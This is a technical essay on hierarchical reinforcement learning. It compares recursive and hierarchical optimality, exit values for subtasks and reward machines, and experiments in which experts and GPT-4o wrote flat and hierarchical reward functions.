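If a designer supplies fixed options, the lower level has nothing to optimize, and SMDP Q-learning converges to the hierarchically optimal values. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved this in the 1990s and also showed that the result is globally optimal if the primitive actions remain available as one-step options. The gap between recursive and hierarchical optimality appears when the subtasks learn from their own rewards, as in MAXQ and in Qian and colleagues' method.

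The subtasks may also fail to reach the goal. In Dietterich's maze, suppose the robot can move back to the left, and the designer ends the left-hand subtask when the robot leaves the room and the right-hand subtask when it leaves the room or reaches the goal. From most squares in the right-hand room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through it. The left-hand subtask then sends it to the right again, and the robot goes back and forth forever. Ending the right-hand subtask only at the goal fixes the problem.

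Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because it makes each subtask's solution independent of where the subtask was called from, so both halves of the taxi job can share one driving routine. A subtask can also leave out irrelevant parts of the state, such as the passenger's destination while the taxi is on its way to the pick-up. Without these omissions, MAXQ needs far more memory than an ordinary Q-learning table, storing 14,000 numbers for the taxi task instead of 3,000.

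### Telling a subtask what its exits are worth

Giving Exit a pseudo-reward of −8 at the near door and −2 at the far one solves the room problem. The totals are then −11 and −7, so Exit chooses the far door. The values have to be accurate. A bonus of 100 for the far door would also work from the starting square, but it would also send the robot to the far door from a square one step from the near door and eight steps from the far one. The near door is better there, with a total of −9 against −10.

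The designer may not know these values in advance. Dietterich describes a 1995 method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves the hierarchy, uses the solution to improve the guesses, and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but must solve the whole problem repeatedly and may be no faster than ignoring the hierarchy. In his own experiments, Dietterich used a pseudo-reward of 0 for endings he wanted and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for all others. These pseudo-rewards make Exit leave by a door but don't help it choose the right one.

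An agent can also learn the exit values as part of its value function. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, compare two ways of splitting an action's value. MAXQ adds the reward for the action itself to the reward for the rest of the subtask. The alternative adds a third part, for everything after the subtask ends:

$$Q=Q_r+Q_c+Q_e.$$

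In the room, the parts for a first move towards each door are:

| First move towards | $Q_r$ | $Q_c$ | $Q_e$ | Two-part sum | Three-part sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near door | −1 | −2 | −8 | −3 | −11 |
| far door | −1 | −4 | −2 | −5 | −7 |

The two-part sum favours the near door and the three-part sum favours the far one. The drawback of $Q_e$ is that it can depend on almost every variable in the state, because it covers all later rewards. For a taxi, it includes the fares of future passengers.

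In Marthi and colleagues' method, each subtask learns the probabilities of ending in different states instead of learning $Q_e$ directly. When a parent calls a subtask, it passes down its estimate of each end state's value, and the subtask averages these estimates, weighted by those probabilities. If the current choice can't affect the end state, the subtask can ignore $Q_e$. A taxi driving to a fixed address can do this, unless the state includes its fuel level, which depends on the route. Even then, the subtask needs to consider only the variables that it affects and that matter to its parent. For example, it can ignore share prices, which may change the driver's future income but don't depend on her route.

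These results assume no discounting. With discounting, finishing a subtask later makes all subsequent rewards worth less, so even a subtask with only one exit may involve a tradeoff between speed and other things.

Marthi and colleagues tested the method on a taxi task with two passengers and 15,552 states. Over ten runs, the recursively optimal learner learned a slightly worse policy than the two hierarchically optimal ones. It took generous passengers to remote places too often because it didn't account for being stuck there afterwards. The loss was small in this task, but it can be as large as the difference in value between the exits.

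Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, change the subtask's reward instead. A reward-respecting subtask collects the main task's reward along the way, plus a stopping value that depends on the estimated value of the final state. In their version, the agent describes each state by a list of features $x_j(s)$ and estimates its value as a weighted sum $\sum_j w_jx_j(s)$. The subtask for feature $i$ replaces that feature's weight with a higher one, $\overline w^{\,i}$:

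$$z^i(s)=\sum_j w_jx_j(s)+(\overline w^{\,i}-w_i)\,x_i(s).$$

The last term is a bonus for stopping where the feature is high. Without it, the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task.

They tried this in a grid of two rooms, where the direct path to the connecting hallway crosses a region with a reward of −1 per step. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and $\gamma=0.99$. The reward-respecting option goes around the region, while a shortest-path option, trained only to reach the hallway quickly, goes straight through. They gave each option to a planner that also had the ordinary actions, so both planners eventually found the best policy, but the one with the reward-respecting option found it much faster. Planning with the shortest-path option was slower than planning with no option, possibly because the planner had to evaluate an extra, rarely useful choice in every state.

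The size of the bonus matters. Sutton and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 for the hallway. At 100, the agent again went straight through the region with penalties, because the bonus outweighed them. In the two-door room, with accurate exit values, the far door is worth 4 more than the near door in Exit, so any bonus above 4 for stopping at the near door also brings back the 11-step trip.

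For a robot that repeats a task indefinitely, the designer may care about average reward per step instead of discounted reward. The Bellman equation for options then becomes

$$h(s)=\max_o\mathbb{E}\big[R-gk+h(s')\big],$$

where $R$ is the undiscounted reward during the option, $g$ is the best achievable average reward per step, and $h$ measures how much better or worse a state is than average. Each step costs $g$, which is what the robot could have earned by using its time well. Suppose the robot earns 1 at the goal and immediately starts again in the first room. Using the far door every time gives $g=1/7$. The exits are then worth $1-8/7\approx-0.14$ at the near door and $1-2/7\approx0.71$ at the far one. After subtracting the cost of reaching each door, Exit compares −0.57 with 0 and chooses the far door.

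Exit values are still necessary with the average-reward equation. If Exit had only the per-step penalty, it would still learn to use the near door. The agent must also learn $g$, which changes as its policies improve, so training at both levels depends on one more changing quantity.

Applying these remedies to $(r_H,r_L)$ would mean giving each option the upper level's value $\max_{o'}Q(o,s',o')$ when it stops in $s'$. To make the levels agree fully, the designer would also have to add the low-level rewards to the upper level's total. The hierarchy would then still organize the learning, but both levels would maximize a single return, defined by an ordinary scalar reward on a state that includes the current and previous options.

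### Learning with hierarchies of reward machines

Hierarchies of reward machines also use SMDP Q-learning, and they have the same limits. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues turn each call into an option. At the bottom, an option tries to make a particular event happen, such as "crate put down". It uses ordinary Q-learning, with a reward of 1 when the event occurs. Higher up, an option tries to finish a whole machine by choosing which calls to make. Its learning target is

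$$r+\gamma^k\max_{o'}q(s',u',\Phi',o'),$$

where $u'$ is the state of that machine after the chosen option has run for $k$ steps, and $\Phi'$ is any condition attached to the call. The reward $r$ comes from the machine itself, which pays 1 when it reaches an accepting state.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues warn that learning several levels at once can be unstable. To reduce the instability, they store a higher-level experience only if the option achieved its goal. The higher level then learns as though the lower level always succeeds, an assumption that becomes more accurate as training goes on. But if an option keeps failing because the environment is random, discarding the failures could make the option look better than it is.

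The values depend on the environment state, the current machine's state and the condition, but not on the rest of the call stack. The policies are therefore at best recursively optimal, and with neural networks they may only approximate recursive optimality.

The machine Pair calls Deliver twice. Suppose the shelter's back door is 3 moves from the depot, but the return trip takes 9 because of a one-way passage. The front door is 5 moves away, and the return trip takes 4. Reaching either door counts as a delivery, and the environment state doesn't show which trip the robot is on. Deliver learns to use the back door because it is closer. After the first pick-up, the robot therefore needs $3+9+3=15$ moves to finish, while always using the front door would take $5+4+5=14$.

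The best plan uses the front door on the first trip and the back door on the second, which takes $5+4+3=12$ moves. This requires Deliver to behave differently depending on which call is running. Marthi and colleagues' agent could learn this plan because its state includes the program's call stack. In Dietterich's framework, each subtask has a single policy that depends only on the environment state, so even the hierarchically optimal policy takes 14 moves. Including the stack saves two moves here, but the robot then has to learn Deliver separately for each place that calls it, unless it can work out which differences matter.

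## Whether hierarchical rewards are easier to write and to learn from

Even when a flat reward can express a task, a hierarchical one might be easier to write or quicker to learn from. Qian and colleagues test this for subtask rewards, first with expert-written rewards and then with rewards written by a language model. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues test it for reward machines, where the hierarchy and the flat machine describe the same task.

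### Rewards written by experts

The robot in Rescue World should finish with one kind of supply before starting on the other, and avoid danger zones while delivering. The iTHOR agent should alternate between apples and eggs, and avoid the stool when handling eggs. The Kitchen agent makes a salad, and only the order of subtasks matters. It should chop the tomato first, then the onion, then the lettuce.

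Qian and colleagues call a policy fully aligned if it gets the highest possible score both for the order of its subtasks and for how it carries them out.

| Domain | Right order, no designed reward | Right order, flat | Right order, hierarchical | Fully aligned, flat | Fully aligned, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
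| Kitchen | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are all multiples of 20, which suggests about five training runs per condition. In Rescue World, the hierarchical agents always got the order right. Their 20% shortfall came from danger zones, which the flat agents handled equally well.

Kitchen is the most informative domain because its state shows what the agent has already chopped. The experts wrote a flat reward that used this record, and the difference between flat and hierarchical rewards disappeared. Both groups even paid the same price for following the preferred order. The task gives 1 for the salad and subtracts 0.01 per step, so agents with no designed reward finished in about 25 steps, while both other groups took about 30. (Both groups reached the maximum score, so this comparison could not have revealed a small advantage for either.)

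The zeros in the other two domains come from the particular flat rewards that the experts wrote, and better ones probably exist. Qian and colleagues attribute the zeros to the fact that a flat reward can't depend on the previous subtask. But the state in Rescue World includes a map of the remaining objects, and the map in their prompts starts with two of each kind, so a flat reward can use the map in the same way as the visible stock at the depot. In iTHOR, a flat reward for one fixed alternating order could earn the full score.

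The scoring rule is also a hand-written hierarchical reward, apparently the same one that trained the hierarchical agents. The experiment shows that ordinary algorithms can learn from such a reward, but it is weaker evidence that flat rewards can't produce the same behaviour.

### Rewards written by GPT-4o

The main experiment used rewards written by GPT-4o, which newer language models have since superseded. Qian and colleagues know of only one earlier study in which a language model wrote rewards for a hierarchical agent, and those rewards covered only task completion.

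For each domain and condition, they asked GPT-4o for 24 candidate rewards, in three batches of eight. The prompt described the task, included parts of the environment's code and stated the specification in English. A program rejected any candidate that did not compile or that referred to variables it could not access, and they used the rest to train agents. Both conditions trained the same kind of two-level agent, so the comparison changes the reward without changing the class of policies.

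In all three domains, flat candidates failed these checks more often than hierarchical ones. The flat candidates that passed were also more likely to produce an agent that didn't complete the task. The next table covers only agents that completed the task.

| Domain | Right order, flat | Right order, hierarchical | Fully aligned, flat | Fully aligned, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 12.50% | 76.92% | 12.50% | 69.23% |
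| iTHOR | 0% | 87.50% | 0% | 62.50% |
| Kitchen | 10.00% | 92.86% | 10.00% | 92.86% |

The 12.5% in Rescue World is probably luck, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. A random order of two food crates and two medical crates would satisfy the specification a third of the time. In iTHOR, agents that learned from the flat rewards did worse than agents with no designed reward, with average total scores of 3.27 and 12.31 respectively. Agents with a hierarchical reward averaged 37.68.

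The paper prints some of GPT-4o's code, which shows how the flat rewards went wrong. In Rescue World, the flat function is meant to give a bonus for picking up the same kind of object as the last one delivered. The function has no input for the last object delivered, so GPT-4o set the variable for it to −1, with a comment that it was "to be inferred from context". No object has the code −1, so the robot can never earn the bonus.

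The flat function for iTHOR assumes that an apple came last whenever the sink contains an apple, even if the agent has put an egg there since. It also gives its bonus of 5 for any attempt to pick something up or put it down, whether the object is an apple or an egg, as long as the kind it expects next is still on the table. Qian and colleagues report that the flat rewards penalized standing near the stool only at the moment of picking up or putting down, so the agents did not learn to go around it. (The printed example has a different fault. It applies the penalty until both eggs are in the sink, even when the agent is carrying an apple.)

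In Kitchen, the flat reward function had all the information it needed, but GPT-4o made an ordinary coding error when writing it. To identify what the agent is chopping, the function converts the agent's move into coordinates, but it swaps the horizontal and vertical directions. When the agent reaches up to a cutting board, the function checks the square to the agent's left. The hierarchical function only has to check whether "chop onion" comes after "chop tomato".

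Kitchen therefore provides the best evidence that hierarchical rewards are easier to write. A flat reward was enough in principle, and experts wrote one that worked, but GPT-4o did so only once. However, the hierarchical function benefited from having a name for each subtask. The prompts ruled out helper functions, so the reward function itself had to determine from coordinates what the agent was chopping. A flat function given a test for "the agent is chopping an onion" might have done just as well.

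A simple flat reward may also work without coordinates. It would penalize every step on which the kitchen contains chopped onion but no chopped tomato, or chopped lettuce but no chopped onion. This works if the state still lists the ingredients after the agent combines them. Newer models might find such a reward or avoid the coordinate error, so the gap could be smaller with them.

### Memory and hierarchy changed together

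Both conditions used the same sentences to specify the desired behaviour. The hierarchical prompts gave each level its own sentences, while the flat prompt combined them into one paragraph and left out the description of the options. A larger difference was that only the high-level functions received the previous option, and the flat functions could not keep their own record of it. Some of the flat functions' errors came from referring to a previous delivery that they had no variable for.

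No baseline gave the flat function the previous option. A reward of the form $r(o^-,s,a)$ would have supplied this memory without more levels, as in the reply based on state augmentation. GPT-4o's flat function for Rescue World already contained the right test and lacked only a value for the last delivery. Its bonus of 1 might have been too small, since it offsets only one extra step, whereas the printed hierarchical function gives 5. For the stool in iTHOR, the missing input is the current option. Without baselines that include these inputs, we can't tell how much of the benefit in Rescue World and iTHOR comes from hierarchy rather than memory.

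The hierarchical condition had another advantage in these two domains because GPT-4o wrote its low-level and high-level rewards separately, and each high-level reward trained an agent on top of a low-level policy that had already passed a test. A single flat reward has to guide both levels, so one mistake can spoil the training of both. This modularity is a benefit of splitting a reward, but it is separate from the ability to express more tasks.

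GPT-4o also did not revise its code. Eureka, the earlier reward-writing system that inspired these prompts, has a language model revise a reward based on how the agent trained with it performs. Qian and colleagues left out this step because at least one candidate in each batch passed their checks. Revision might have helped the flat condition more, since its code had more errors to fix, but it would have required a way to score the agents during training.

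Counting only agents that completed the task makes the samples small. With at most 24 candidates, 76.92% must be 10 out of 13, and 92.86% must be 13 out of 14. The flat condition's 10% in Kitchen is 1 out of 10, since only one candidate followed the specification. Out of all 24 candidates, the hierarchical condition produced a fully aligned agent 38% of the time in Rescue World and 54% in Kitchen, while the flat condition did so 4% of the time in Kitchen. Leaving out the failures makes both methods look more reliable than they are, but it doesn't create the gap between them. Filtering on completion is also realistic, because a designer can usually tell whether an agent completes the task.

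People also noticed the gap. Qian and colleagues recruited 40 people online and kept the responses of the 30 who passed attention checks, 15 for Rescue World and 15 for Kitchen. Each person watched videos of agents from both conditions, without knowing which was which, and rated how well the agents followed the written specification from 1 to 5.

| Specification | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
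| Rescue World, finish one kind first | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue World, overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Kitchen, chopping order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

The ratings for avoiding danger zones were similar in the two conditions, as expected, because a flat reward can express that rule. The study confirms that the automatic scores match what people see. It can't resolve the question about memory, because the agents in the videos came from the same two conditions.

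### Learning a machine from experience

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues consider it impractical to write a hierarchy of reward machines by hand, so their agent learns the machines as it learns to act. It records the events in each episode and whether the episode succeeded, failed or did neither. A logic program then searches for the smallest machine that accepts every successful record, rejects every failed one and leaves the rest undecided. If a later episode contradicts the machine, the program searches again. The agent starts with simple tasks, and its machines for harder tasks can call those it has already learned.

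They compared this method with four ways of learning a flat machine, averaging over five runs with a limit of two hours. For getting a bucket of milk, which takes three events, the learning times were:

| Method | Type of machine | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Their method | hierarchy | 1.5 |
| Their method | flat | 3.2 |
| JIRP | flat | 17.1 |
| DeepSynth | flat | 325.6 |
| LRM | flat | 347.5 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same learning method. The hierarchy's 1.5 seconds leaves out the time to learn the bucket-making machine it calls, which is about 0.9 seconds. Including it brings the total to about 2.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 for the flat machine. DeepSynth and LRM take much longer because they look for a machine that predicts the next event well, which leads to large machines in a world where almost any event can happen at any time. DeepSynth's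 machine had about 13 states and 93 transitions for a task that needs four states and three transitions.

Hierarchy helps much more on harder tasks. The agent learned the top-level machine for making a book in about three minutes and the one for baking a cake in 75 seconds. Flat learners either did not finish or produced large machines that barely reflected the structure of the task.

The second environment, WaterWorld, is a box of moving coloured balls that the agent has to touch in a given order. One task is to touch red and then green, and also blue and then cyan, with either pair first. The agent learned the top machine for this task in 4.5 seconds, but the flat learners timed out. Notation was part of the problem for three of them. They label transitions with complete sets of events instead of logical formulas, so even "red, then green" can need 64 transitions instead of two. The flat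 version of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' method uses formulas, so notation doesn't explain why it timed out.

The hierarchical learner has help that a flat learner starting from scratch does not. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tell it how many levels each task has, and it practises the easier tasks first. It then reuses the policies it learned on those tasks to explore. In the hardest grid, which has four rooms with lava in each, an agent using only primitive actions needed 128 times as many episodes as one reusing its earlier policies to collect enough successful examples of the milk task. Reuse helped much less in open grids without lava, where success by chance is common.

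A larger library of machines also slows learning, because the search has to consider every machine that the new one might call. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues limited the search to the machines that each task needs, learning in the crafting world became five to seven times faster. A designer who doesn't know in advance which machines are useful can't limit the search this way.

### Learning to act with a given machine

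The cleanest way to test whether hierarchy speeds up learning is to give the agent a finished machine, as Furelos-Blanco and colleagues did with handcrafted hierarchies and the smallest equivalent flat machines. Both versions track the same events and give the same reward for the whole task, so neither gives the agent the extra information that complicates the comparison in iTHOR and Rescue World.

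In the four-room grid with lava, agents learned the milk task about equally fast with the flat and hierarchical versions. They learned two longer tasks, baking a cake and making a book and a quill, faster with the hierarchy. In one comparison, flat and hierarchical agents used the same options for triggering single events, such as reaching a particular object. The hierarchical agents could also learn to complete an entire machine that another machine calls, such as the one for a book, and get a reward when they succeeded. A flat agent had to choose the entire sequence of events correctly before it got any reward for its choices.

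Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also tried a flat method that learns about all the machine's states from each step, by working out what reward the agent would have received in each state. It was slower than the hierarchy on the hard tasks because the reward still came only at the end. The hierarchy helped less when the agent could reach the goal whichever options it chose, as in grids without lava, or when rewards were easy to find, as in small grids and WaterWorld.

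Frequent rewards don't require a hierarchy, though. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, trained a Pacman agent with flat rewards. The agent wins if it eats all the food before a ghost catches it. When the reward depended only on winning or losing, the agent won 0.6% of its games after 1,000 training episodes. An extra reward of 1 for each food pellet raised this to 78%, and an extra reward of 10 raised it to 93.6%. By 2,500 episodes, all three versions won at least 96%, so the extra reward mainly affected how fast the agent learned.

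Zhai and colleagues explain the speed-up in deterministic environments by counting rounds of value iteration. In each round, information about a reward spreads back by one step. If the only reward is eight steps away, the agent needs eight rounds before its values can guide it from the start. If rewards along the path are never more than three steps apart, three rounds are enough. Their results assume that the agent can reach each rewarded subgoal only once per episode, which is true of eating a given pellet but not of staying alive. When the Pacman agent also got a reward of 1 for every step it survived, it concentrated on dodging the ghost and won only 12.9% of its games after 2,500 episodes.

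A flat reward machine could also reward the cake-baking agent for each completed ingredient. This might close part of the gap with the hierarchy, but it can also change what the agent learns. Zhai and colleagues show that when several routes pass through different subgoals, an agent with subgoal rewards learns faster but may settle on a longer route to the goal, much as Exit chose the near door when its own reward did not account for the rest of the trip.
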